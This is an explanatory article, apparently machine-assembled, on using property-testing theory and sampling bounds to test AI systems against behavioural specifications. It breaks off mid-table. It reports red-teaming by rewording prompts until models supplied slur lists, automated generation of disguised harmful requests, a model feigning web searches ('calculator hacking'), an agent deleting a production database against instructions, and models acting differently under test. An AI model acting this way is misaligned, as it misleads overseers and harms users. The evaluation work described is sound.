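# Testing AI systems against behavioural specifications by sampling when failures are concentrated

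## What a property tester promises

In property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, an algorithm examines a small part of a very large object and decides whether the whole object has some property or is far from having it. The object can be an AI system. Suppose a bank's chatbot must never reveal a customer's data to anyone else, and the bank's engineers can run and check only 3,000 conversations before they release it. They can't check every conversation people might have with it. Property testing theory lets them work out exactly what they can conclude from the 3,000, which is less than they might hope.

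### The definition

The theory treats the system as a function f, which takes an input x (here, everything the chatbot receives in one conversation) and returns an output f(x). A chatbot that picks its words partly at random is still a function if the random seed counts as part of the input. A behavioural specification is a requirement on the outputs, such as "no reply contains another customer's data". The property Π is the set of all functions that satisfy the specification.

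To say how badly a system violates a specification, one needs a distance. Let D be the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs turn up. The distance between two functions f and g is the probability that they disagree on a random input:

δ(f, g) = Pr[f(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The distance from f to the property is the distance from f to the nearest function in Π. If this distance is greater than ε, then f is ε-far from the property. The textbook version weights every input equally, but Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998) allow any input distribution in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*. A bank needs this because its customers do not type every possible input equally often.

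For the chatbot, this distance is the probability that a random conversation contains a leak, also known as the failure mass. The specification is pointwise, meaning that a judge can decide from a single conversation whether it contains a leak. The nearest function that satisfies the specification therefore behaves exactly like the chatbot wherever the chatbot is harmless, and does something harmless wherever the chatbot leaks. If the bank sets ε at 0.1%, an ε-far chatbot leaks in more than one conversation in a thousand.

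A tester for Π is a randomised procedure that receives ε, looks at f on some inputs, and meets two conditions, which Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, states as follows:

1. If f has the property, the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3.
2. If f is ε-far from the property, the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3.

Both probabilities come from the tester's own random choices, and both conditions must hold for every function, not just a typical one. The tester therefore has to be random. If the engineers used a fixed list of 3,000 test conversations, they would accept a chatbot that behaves perfectly in those 3,000 and leaks in all the others.

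Ron (2008) explains in *Property Testing* that the set-up resembles a statistical hypothesis test, in which having the property is the null hypothesis and being ε-far from having it is the alternative.

### Two kinds of error, and how to shrink them

The obvious tester for the chatbot draws conversations at random and rejects if any of them contains a leak. It can miss a leaky chatbot by chance, but if the judge makes no mistakes, it never rejects a chatbot that does not leak. A tester that accepts every function in Π with probability 1 has one-sided error. When the chatbot tester rejects, the engineers can read the conversation containing the leak as evidence.

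For some specifications, a tester that looks at only a small sample cannot avoid sometimes rejecting a good model. Suppose a lender has a file of one million loan applications and requires its screening model to approve more than half of them. Goldreich analyses this problem as a string of zeros and ones in which the ones must be in the majority. With ε at 10%, a sample of 300 applications is enough. By Chebyshev's inequality, the approval rate in the sample falls within 5 percentage points of the true rate with probability at least 2/3, so the tester can accept whenever the sample rate exceeds 45%. It will usually accept a model that approves more than half of the file and usually reject one that approves 40% or less. Either verdict can be wrong, so the tester has two-sided error. To avoid ever rejecting a good model, it would have to look at 500,000 or more applications before rejecting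 any model, because after 499,999 refusals the rest of the file could still consist entirely of approvals.

The error probability of one third is a convention, and any constant below one half would work. The bank's engineers can reduce the error by running the tester t times with fresh randomness and taking the majority verdict. If each run errs with probability at most 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−t/18), which shrinks exponentially as t grows. The error probability is therefore below 1% with 83 runs and below one in a million with 249.

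A tester with one-sided error needs even fewer runs. It never rejects a chatbot that meets the specification, so the engineers can reject as soon as any run does. An ε-far chatbot passes only if all t runs accept it, which happens with probability at most (1/3)^t. That probability is below 1% after five runs and below one in a million after thirteen.

Repetition makes the tester more reliable at telling Π from functions that are ε-far. It does nothing about functions that are neither.

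### The gap between satisfying and far

Neither condition covers a chatbot that leaks in some conversations but in no more than 0.1% of them. Goldreich and colleagues allow the tester "arbitrary behavior" on such functions, so a correct tester may accept, reject, or do either at random. The table shows what this means for the bank if the tester draws all 3,000 conversations independently and rejects on any leak. Such a tester accepts with probability (1 − p)^3000, where p is the share of conversations with a leak.

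| Share of conversations with a leak | Leaks per million conversations | What a correct tester must do (ε = 0.1%) | Chance that this tester accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | accept with probability at least 2/3 | 100% |
| 0.001% | 10 | nothing | 97% |
| 0.01% | 100 | nothing | 74% |
| 0.05% | 500 | nothing | 22% |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | reject with probability at least 2/3 | 0.2% |

A chatbot with a hundred leaks per million conversations violates a specification that it never leak, yet it passes the test about three times in four. Acceptance is therefore at best evidence that the failure mass is not much above ε, not that it is zero.

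The definition also doesn't depend on where the failures occur. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns the account of a customer who has died, and that the chatbot leaks in all of these conversations and no others. Its failure mass is 0.01%, the same as that of a chatbot that leaks at random once in 10,000 conversations, so the tester treats the two alike. Failures are concentrated when, as in the first case, they fill much of a small region of the input space and are rare or absent outside it.

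Without this gap, the tester would lose almost all the advantage of sampling. Suppose the lender's model approves either 500,001 applications or exactly 500,000, scattered at random through the file, and only the model that approves 500,001 meets the requirement. Goldreich proves that if an algorithm looks at q of the n entries, its probabilities of accepting the two models differ by at most q/n. To accept the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability at most 1/3, it therefore has to look at at least a third of the file, or about 333,000 applications, compared with the 300 that were enough when borderline cases were set aside.

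Goldreich lists several situations in which this is a fair trade. The objects in question may be known to come in two kinds only, those that have the property and those that are far from it, so that the gap is empty in practice. Or being close to the property may be nearly as good as having it, or cheap to repair. Or the tester may serve as a first filter, with a more expensive exact check for whatever passes. For the chatbot the first two look doubtful. There is no general reason why a system should leak either never or more than once in a thousand conversations, and a leak does its harm before anyone repairs it. Using the test as a filter makes more sense, since it can save the bank from further work on a chatbot that is plainly unfit. (If a small failure rate is acceptable, the right tool is a tolerant tester, which must also accept functions that are merely close to the property.)

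### When the approximate question is empty

The gap can also contain every input that violates a specification. Goldreich's example is even parity, the set of strings of zeros and ones with an even number of ones. An algorithm must read every bit to decide exactly whether a string belongs to this set, because changing any one bit reverses the answer. For the same reason, a string of n bits is always within one bit of the set, which is a distance of at most 1/n. When ε is 1/n or larger, no string is ε-far, so the second condition never applies, and a tester that accepts everything without reading any bits meets the definition.

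The same problem can arise with realistic specifications, such as "there is at least one message that makes the chatbot hand over to a human". Any chatbot can be made to satisfy this one by changing its output on a single input, so even a chatbot that never hands over is very close to satisfying it. Before testing a specification, it is worth asking whether an ε-far system could exist and what it would look like.

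A specification may be trivial to test even when its opposite is hard. Goldreich describes an error-correcting code (a set of strings that differ from one another in many places) for which a tester with ε = 0.1 must read more than a twentieth of the string to tell members from strings far from the code. A tester for *not* belonging to this code can accept every string without reading any of it, because every member is one bit away from a non-member.

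### Samples, queries and learning

A tester can learn about the system from samples or queries. A sample is an input drawn at random from the input distribution, together with the system's output on it. The bank's logs of real conversations are samples to the extent that future customers resemble past ones. A query is an input that the tester chooses, again with the system's output. Queries give the tester much more power, even if it chooses them all in advance, because it can choose inputs that are related to each other. For example, a function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. To test this, the tester described in Goldreich (2017), *Introduction to Property Testing*, picks x and y at random and queries x, y and x + y. In a large domain, a handful of independent samples would almost never include two inputs and their sum.

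A tester that chooses its queries can need far fewer than one limited to random samples. Goldreich and colleagues study testing whether a graph is bipartite, meaning its vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group. If the tester can check whether any two vertices it chooses share an edge, the number of checks it needs depends on ε but not on the size of the graph. If it sees only random pairs of vertices, the number of pairs must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of vertices. A smaller sample will probably contain no two pairs that share a vertex, and without such pairs it cannot show that the graph is not bipartite.

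A tester is non-adaptive if it fixes all its queries before it sees any answer, like an engineer who runs a prepared script against the chatbot. It is adaptive if it may choose each query based on earlier answers, like an engineer who follows up an odd reply. Adaptivity can reduce the number of queries at most exponentially. If each query has two possible answers, a non-adaptive tester can replace ten adaptive queries with all the queries that could have come up, of which there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. The actual reduction depends on the property.

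Testing also differs from learning, where the algorithm may assume that the function belongs to a known class but must output an approximate description of it. A tester outputs only a verdict, but that verdict must also be correct for functions far outside the class.

### Origins, and a namesake

Property testing grew out of checking computer programs. The linearity test comes from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993), whose first version appeared in 1990. Goldreich and colleagues credit the first general formulation to Rubinfeld and Sudan's *Robust Characterizations of Polynomials with Applications to Program Testing* (1996), which used queries and weighted all inputs equally. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron then extended the idea to graphs, arbitrary input distributions and testers that see only random samples, and began the systematic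 study of the subject.

Software engineers use a similar name, property-based testing, for a different method. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a method in which users write executable specifications and a program checks them against many automatically generated inputs. The method goes back to QuickCheck, a library from 2000 for the programming language Haskell, but according to *Etymology of property-based testing* (MacIver, 2018), the name was only attached to it in 2006, with a version for the language Erlang. In property-based testing, a "property" is a rule that should hold for every input, which property testers would call the specification.

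Both methods use random inputs, but a QuickCheck-style tool aims to find one input that breaks the rule, which it then shrinks to a minimal example for the programmer. If it finds none, it normally reports no ε or probability of error. The programmer could calculate a bound from the number of independent inputs tried, but it would hold only for the generator's distribution, and programmers choose generators to find bugs, not to imitate real use.

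An example in *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents write such tests, shows how much the results depend on the generator. A faulty sorting program drops any element equal to the one it uses to split the list, so it fails exactly when a list has repeated elements. If the generator produces lists of ten whole numbers, each drawn evenly from a million values, about 0.0045% of the lists contain a repeat, and several thousand runs without a failure would not be surprising. If it draws the numbers from 0 to 9, the program fails on 99.96% of the lists.

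## Stating the specification, the judge and the input distribution

Developers usually start with a sentence in a document rather than a mathematically defined property. The document might be a usage policy, a model specification or a system card (a report on how a model behaved in tests before its release). The sentence often doesn't specify which inputs it covers, who decides whether an output violates it, or how much weight each input carries. The tester has to settle all three before sampling, and any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail.

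### From a sentence to a property

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) discusses a sentence from the system card of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, about a benchmark of questions that tempt models to rely on social stereotypes. According to the system card, Claude abstains on questions that it has enough information to answer, which makes it less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

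The first half is about how often something happens, since Claude presumably answers some of these questions. The second half is about every output. To turn the second half into a property, the tester fixes the set X of inputs that the claim covers and, for each input x in X, the set A(x) of acceptable outputs. The property is then

Π = {g : g(x) is in A(x) for every x in X}.

The judge is whoever or whatever decides if an output belongs to A(x).

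Moshood and colleagues took X to include requests for ethnic slurs. Claude refused one such request from a public benchmark. When they changed the wording and the ethnic group, it supplied a list of slurs, presented as useful for education or content moderation, and it did so again in four more runs. They count this as a counterexample to the claim. If X contains only the questions in the stereotype benchmark, it isn't one, because that benchmark has no requests for slurs. The narrow reading of X fits the claim's context better, but the broad one is closer to what a customer would want to know.

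It is also worth checking that every input in X has at least one acceptable output. Suppose the bank's chatbot must answer every question about a joint account and must never tell one holder about the other's purchases. If one holder asks for a full statement, no reply meets both requirements. The property is then the empty set, and under Goldreich's definition, every system is infinitely far from it.

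### Pointwise, relational and aggregate specifications

A specification that can be written with sets A(x) is pointwise. Its failure set F contains the inputs on which f gives an unacceptable output. As with the bank's chatbot, changing the outputs on F is both necessary and sufficient to repair f, so

distance from f to Π = Pr[x is in F] = failure mass.

A relational specification compares outputs on two or more inputs. For example, a lender may require its screening model to make the same decision on two applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the decisions differ, neither is wrong by itself. The distance is no longer the share of comparisons that fail. Suppose the lender has 1,000 such pairs, all equally likely, and the model makes different decisions in 40 of them. Changing one decision in each of those 40 pairs would make the model meet the specification, so the distance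 is 40 out of 2,000 applications, or 2%, although 4% of the pairs fail.

An aggregate specification limits a rate over many inputs, such as "The agent breaks a rule in at most 1% of tasks", so a single violation is not enough to refute it. If the true rate is 3% and no single task carries much weight, the nearest system that meets the limit behaves properly in another 2% of tasks, so the agent's distance from the specification is 2%. A tester with ε set at 2% or more is not required to reject this agent.

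*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an aggregate compliance score of this kind, the share of tasks in which a language model judge finds no violation. It leaves safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. For harms that severe, a pointwise specification is usually better.

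A test meant to compare outputs can easily measure a rate instead. Rabanser and colleagues want agents to respond the same way to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Their score divides the success rate on reworded tasks by the success rate on the original ones, and is capped at 1. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks, and after rewording it fails on 20 of those 80 but succeeds on the 20 it failed before. Its score is 1, even though rewording changed the result of 40 tasks.

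The wording of a claim can also reverse what counts as evidence. Moshood and colleagues quote a documented claim that models "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts" even without elaborate tricks. A harmful reply supports this claim. If the claim means that at least one such attempt succeeds, it is also trivial to test, for the same reason as the rule that some message must lead to a human.

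### Random outputs and whole episodes

Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a leak on one run and a harmless reply on the next. Each test point is therefore a pair (x, r), where x is an input drawn from the input distribution and r is a random seed drawn as the system would draw it. If p(x) is the probability of a violation on input x, the failure mass is the average of p(x) over the input distribution. Each independent sample requires a new draw of both x and r.

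Results can vary a lot between runs. Moshood and colleagues found 312 cases in which, according to automated judges, a model refused a harmful request but complied with a reworded version. They ran each reworded request four more times. The judges classified 79% of the repeat runs as compliant for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 81% for Claude Opus 4.8, so about one repeat in five did not reproduce the original result.

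The failure mass is an average, so it is 10% both for an agent that always fails on one task in ten and never on the rest, and for an agent that fails on every task with probability one in ten. The difference matters to users because retrying a failed task helps only with the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running every task several times and computing (2p − 1)² for each, where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if all runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed. With many runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second about 0.64.

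Randomness also makes a specification that says "never" hard to satisfy. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible reply some probability, however small, so without a filter on its outputs it can't strictly satisfy a specification that forbids some reply to some input. A developer who would accept one leak in a billion conversations should write that limit into the specification.

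For an AI agent, which acts through software tools over many steps, the unit of testing is a whole episode. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A judge who saw only the delete command would not know that anything was wrong. The input therefore has to contain the task, the starting state of files and accounts, and every source of randomness, including the user's replies and the tools, and the output is the full record of the episode.

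Twenty episodes of 50 steps give 20 independent samples, not 1,000, because the steps within an episode depend on each other. Violation rates per step and per episode also differ widely. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, about 9.5% of its 100-step episodes contain a violation.

When an agent uses tools, they become part of the function under test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated episodes for customer-service agents in which every tool that would change a record returns a made-up response instead. The engineers could run 100 episodes in under ten minutes, and they caught failed tool calls. But the simulation did not test delays, lasting changes to records or other side effects. The episodes would not reveal, for example, that an agent refunds a customer twice when the payment system is slow to confirm the first refund.

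### How many published claims can be tested?

Moshood and colleagues also tried to turn system cards into tests systematically, with a method they call LEST. A program picked out the sections of the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cards that covered mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, or fairness, and extracted 178 candidate statements. Three researchers then applied a fixed list of rules to each statement, counting assertions of a concrete result or behaviour as claims and excluding plans for the future, example prompts and descriptions of a benchmark. This left 56 claims.

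The researchers next asked, for each of the 56 claims, whether anyone could write a prompt whose answer would be evidence for or against it. This was possible for 29 claims. Of the rest, 18 concerned internal behaviour or a testing process that outsiders can't observe, six concerned one component in isolation, such as a guardrail, and three couldn't be settled objectively by any prompt. The proportion of testable claims was higher for Claude (20 of 31) than for GPT-5.5 (9 of 25).

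Prompts from an existing benchmark covered even fewer claims, only 17 of the 29 testable ones. The researchers selected 97 of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and matched them to claims one by one. A prompt matched a claim only if the reply would be evidence about that particular claim, so sharing a subject was not enough.

Another difficulty is that checking for refusals is the right test for only 11 of the 29 claims. The others need a judge of accuracy, supportiveness or some other quality. Nine of the 11 had a matching prompt. LEST reworded the prompts automatically, by substituting synonyms, paraphrasing or changing the group that a prompt named, and sent 1,836 variants to both models. The models had refused more than 95% of the original prompts, but the variants produced counterexamples to six of the nine claims, even after human reviewers rejected most of the apparent failures.

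These figures depend on judgement more than they may seem to. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.91 on whether a statement is a claim, but only 0.46 on whether a refusal is the right test of it. The program also found just 10 of the 15 sections that people considered relevant, so a fuller search might find more claims.

### From policies to logic

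Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Shield*, start from rules about what AI systems must not do. Their program, POLARIS, uses 16 policies from nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents. A language model first splits each policy into single prohibitions, so that a ban on distributing drugs or firearms becomes two rules. It then writes each rule in first-order logic, a formal language with variables and quantifiers:

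for all x, y, …: P(x, y, …) implies a violation of rule i.

Here P is a list of conditions, for instance that x is a user, y is a weapon, and x receives instructions for building y. POLARIS builds a graph that links the people, objects and actions from all the rules, and adds plausible connections, such as one between a chemistry laboratory and the chemicals inside it. It then takes random walks through the graph. A walk can combine several rules into one scenario, which a language model writes up as a request with an innocent-looking background story.

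Lu and colleagues generated 28,660 requests, with at least one for every rule, in under five hours for $70.52. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, one automated judge counted 13,722 failures with POLARIS and 2,850 with the next most productive set of prompts. On Llama-2, however, the same judge counted more failures with an existing benchmark (1,034) than with POLARIS (832).

These counts depend on how many prompts are run, so they aren't failure rates. A benchmark of 440 prompts, each run once, can't produce more than 440 failures, however unsafe the model is. Lu and colleagues matched the number of requests only when comparing POLARIS with a rival program that also generates its own attacks. Their results are good evidence that POLARIS finds many failures efficiently, but they don't show how often a model violates a policy in use.

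The logic itself gave a modest gain, with about 92.9% of the requests staying faithful to the policy, compared with 88.9% when a language model worked directly from the policy text. A language model judge found 92% of the translated formulas correct, and POLARIS relies on an automatic filter to remove bad ones. POLARIS handles only single requests, not longer conversations or agents.

The logic describes forbidden situations, but a judge still has to decide whether a given reply is a violation. Judges can differ widely, so changing the judge changes the property being tested. For one set of attacks on the model Qwen-7B, Lu and colleagues report 2,294 failures with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 700 with DeepSeek-R1.

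Comparisons between two systems can also mislead if the judge makes more mistakes on one of them. In tests on realistic traffic, GPT-5.5 pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, according to automated labels. OpenAI suggested that false alarms might explain the difference. The blogger thezvi replies in *GPT 5.5* that a developer should assume the worst if it has not had time to check such an explanation.

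### The input distribution decides what counts as far

Suppose the bank's chatbot leaks in 20% of conversations about joint accounts and in no others. If ε is 0.1%, the source of the test conversations determines whether the chatbot is ε-far from the specification. The shares in this table are invented.

| Source of test conversations | Share about joint accounts | Failure mass | ε-far? |
|---|---|---|---|
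| Benchmark of privacy questions | 25% | 5% | yes |
| Synthetic prompts from a language model | 0.01% | 0.002% | no |
| Last month's real conversations | 1% | 0.2% | yes |
| Even choice among eight account types | 12.5% | 2.5% | yes |

A benchmark gives weight only to the prompts on its list. It is useful for comparing models because they are all tested on the same prompts, but its failure rate can differ from the rate in use. Many benchmarks are deliberately hard. For example, OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests from real use and from people who tried to provoke failures. This result doesn't measure how often Astra would fail with a bank's ordinary customers.

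Synthetic prompts are easy to produce and can cover situations that have not yet arisen. How often each situation appears among them depends on the method that generates them. In the table, the language model hardly ever produced prompts about joint accounts. A random walk like the one in POLARIS tends to visit well-connected ideas most often, whether or not users ask about them.

Uniform choice works when inputs have a clear structure. The bank could list eight account types, five languages and 50 kinds of request, and test all 2,000 combinations equally often, however rare they are in practice. Anyone can then see what the weights are. But the weights depend on how the bank draws up its list. If it splits "joint account" into four subtypes and leaves the other types alone, joint accounts go from one-eighth of the test to four-elevenths. The list also fixes only the combination, so somebody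 still has to choose the wording of each conversation.

Real conversations come closest to the weights that matter for customers. The bank can take them from its logs, remove the old chatbot's last reply, and let the new chatbot answer instead. OpenAI says this approach is better for understanding the range of risks likely to appear in deployment, while targeted evaluations are better for rare but severe ones.

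### How well does replayed traffic predict real failures?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and they used an automated judge to check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

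Predicted and actual rates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. The researchers also compared their method with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replayed traffic correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance.

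For GPT-5.4, however, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model gave forecasts that were, on average, no worse than those from replayed traffic. Many rates had barely changed. The replay method was more useful for the 11 rates that did change, and it beat the simple forecast for eight of them.

Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. They estimate that if they had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

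The researchers also excluded ChatGPT traffic from business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A low failure rate on the remaining traffic is therefore weak evidence that the rate would be low for a company that mostly sends in documents.

Outsiders have no access to such logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that AI use has since changed. The predictions were worse, off by a factor of 2.4 on average compared with 1.75 for recent private data, but they still gave a rough idea of which failures were common.

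Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original episode. Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding episodes from OpenAI staff and used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. A second model was given pairs of one real and one simulated episode and had to pick the real one. With the simplest imitation, it chose the simulated episode 11.6% of the time. This error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original code, the earlier tool results and read-only access to network services.

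OpenAI now uses replayed traffic in its release process. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it rewrite the final replies in recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and estimated rates of disallowed content from the results. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports a similar simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol.

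### From the test distribution to deployment

If the test distribution differs from real use, a tester can still say something about real use by limiting how much they differ. Write D for the test distribution and D′ for the deployment distribution. Let ρ be a number such that, for every set S of inputs,

D′(S) ≤ ρ · D(S).

In words, no set of inputs is more than ρ times as likely in deployment as in the test. The failure set F is one such set, so

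deployment failure mass = D′(F) ≤ ρ · D(F) = ρ × test failure mass.

This one-line argument needs no knowledge of where the failures are, because the inequality holds for every set.

A mismatch between the bank's synthetic prompts and real conversations can greatly weaken the bound. Joint accounts come up in 0.01% of the synthetic prompts and in 1% of real conversations, so ρ is at least 100. If a test on the synthetic prompts shows that the failure mass is at most 1 in 10,000, the best bound the bank can claim for deployment is 100 times larger, or 1 in 100. If another topic is even more underrepresented in the synthetic prompts, ρ is larger and the bound is weaker.

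The failure mass in real use can be as high as the bound allows. A chatbot that leaks in every conversation about a joint account, and in no others, has a failure mass of 1 in 10,000 in the test and 1 in 100 in real use. To promise at most 1 leak in 1,000 real conversations with ρ at 100, the bank would have to show that the test failure mass is at most 1 in 100,000.

The same rule applies to distances from relational properties, because the inputs that one must change to repair the system also form a set, and their probability grows by at most a factor of ρ. Aggregate specifications need more care because the rate they constrain depends on the distribution. For example, a model that approves more than half of the applications in the test may approve fewer than half in deployment.

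The bank can limit ρ by including real traffic in its test. If a share λ of the test conversations comes from the deployment distribution, every set of inputs has a test probability at least λ times its deployment probability, so ρ is at most 1/λ. With half the test drawn from real conversations, ρ is at most 2, however the bank chooses the other half. Sampling uniformly from N possible inputs also bounds ρ, since every input has test probability 1/N and ρ therefore can't exceed N. That bound may be tolerable for 2,000 fixed test messages, but N is vastly larger for free text.

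If the test omits a kind of input that occurs in deployment, no finite ρ exists. Suppose the bank launches a savings product after the test, and 2% of later conversations are about it. If ρ is valid for all other inputs, the deployment failure mass is at most ρ times the test failure mass, plus 2%. The bank can't get this bound below 2% by testing more old conversations.

The rule also assumes that the system and the judge stay the same. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking was about 21 times as common in deployment as forecast, mostly because the test environment behaved differently from the real one. No limit on how much the inputs change would have accounted for this difference, and none would account for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

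### Why ρ is seldom known for language

When the inputs are language, a tester can usually show that ρ is large but not that it is small. Finding one topic that is 100 times as common in real use proves that ρ is at least 100. Proving that ρ is at most 100 would require ruling out a larger ratio for every set of inputs, including sets nobody has thought to name.

Counting how often each input occurs doesn't help, because long conversations hardly ever repeat word for word. If a sample of 100,000 test conversations and a sample of 100,000 real ones have none in common, the observed ratio of each conversation's frequencies in the two samples is either zero or infinite, which is not a useful estimate.

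Grouping conversations by topic makes the counts usable, but it hides differences within each topic. The bank might raise the share of its test prompts about joint accounts to 1%, to match real use. If those prompts are all written as if from couples on good terms, and many real ones come from people who are divorcing, the test could still miss the conversations most likely to cause a leak.

The results of Williams and colleagues are encouraging, but they don't give a value for ρ. Their factor of about 2.5 comes from comparing how often the same model misbehaved on older and newer conversations, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The ratio could be far larger for a failure that they didn't track or that was too rare to measure.

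Use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues say the reasons include new tools, world events, privacy settings and the seasons. They found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. They suggest testing on the most recent traffic.

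A distribution-free tester's guarantee holds for any input distribution, but the tester still needs samples from that distribution. Before release, the bank has no samples of future conversations, so it can only state its result for conversations like those in its logs and name the months they came from.

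## How many samples a pointwise specification needs

Once the bank has chosen its specification, judge and input distribution, it has to decide how many conversations to test. For a pointwise specification, the number depends on the failure mass ε the bank wants to rule out and the risk δ it will accept of passing a chatbot whose failure mass is above ε. It doesn't depend on how many different conversations are possible.

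### The basic law

If a chatbot has failure mass p, a random conversation is free of leaks with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations are all free of leaks with probability

(1 − p)^n.

The bank's tester rejects on any leak, so a chatbot with p above ε passes with probability below (1 − ε)^n. Since 1 − ε is less than e^(−ε), this probability is at most δ whenever

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε.

The table gives the smallest sufficient n, calculated from (1 − ε)^n itself.

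| Failure mass to rule out | Error 1/3 | Error 5% | Error 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,099 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,986 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,098,612 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Ruling out a failure mass ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. The bank's 3,000 conversations are just enough to rule out a leak rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

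The 5% column leads to a shortcut called the rule of three. Because ln 20 is about 3, a tester who sees no failures in n samples can put a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure mass. If the failure mass were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This does not mean that the failure mass has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that probability depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Only independent samples count towards n, so 3,000 near-copies of one prompt provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate conversations.

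A cleverer analysis of the same random samples can't do much better. Suppose two chatbots are identical except that one is harmless and the other leaks on a randomly placed set of conversations whose total probability is just above ε. If the sample contains no conversation from that set, both chatbots produce the same results, and any tester that usually accepts the first will usually accept the second. A tester that keeps both kinds of error to 5% therefore needs at least about 29,400 samples, compared with 29,956 for the simple test. If both error rates can be as high as one third, the minimum falls to about 6,900, but a tester can only reach it by rejecting a third of clean results at random. To save more than this, the engineers need some idea of where the failures are.

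### A rare rule in a board game

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) measured what happens when a sample is too small to include a rare case. A language model reads the rules of a game and writes a program, called a world model, that simulates the game. The world model must reproduce every move in a sample of games played at random before a separate search program uses it to choose moves.

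One of the games was a chess variant on a 5 × 5 board with an added rule: if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided 76 of 3,000 random games, so its rate r is about 2.5%. A check of N random games misses the rule with probability (1 − r)^N, which is 36% for N = 40.

Aguilar Martín left this rule out of the instructions and had a language model write the simulation 20 times, each time with a new sample of about 40 games. The rule came up in ten of the samples, and all ten programs failed the check. Of the other ten programs, nine passed and the other failed for an unrelated reason. The law predicts that about seven samples would miss the rule, so the ten that did are well within the range of chance. A check of 117 games would have brought the probability of missing the rule below 5%.

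The search program played badly when it used the nine programs that passed. Against an opponent with the correct rules, it scored 34.5%, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 49.9% when it had the correct rules too. The missing rule matters more in good play than in random play because good players often reach move 100. The rule decided about half of their games, roughly 20 times the rate in the test.

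A larger sample doesn't help much if it comes from the wrong distribution. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a deliberately faulty program made no mistakes in 2,000 random games but lost every game against a competent opponent. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a competently played one exposed the fault.

### When some samples fail

If the test turns up leaks, the bank may want to know how common they are. Suppose the engineers find k leaks in n conversations. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a range for the failure mass, with limits p_low and p_high that solve

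Pr[k or more leaks, if the failure mass is p_low] = 2.5%

Pr[k or fewer leaks, if the failure mass is p_high] = 2.5%.

The probabilities come from the binomial distribution. Whatever the true failure mass, the interval contains it in at least 95% of repeated tests.

For three leaks in 3,000 conversations, the observed rate is 0.1% and the 95% interval runs from 0.021% to 0.29%. The upper limit is 14 times the lower one, so the exact rate is still very uncertain. If the bank only cares about the upper limit, it can assign the whole 5% chance of error to that limit, which lowers it to 0.26%.

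The same calculation shows how many more samples a test needs if it is planned to allow a few failures. The table gives the number of samples needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure mass is at most 1 in 10,000.

| Failures allowed | Samples needed |
|---|---|
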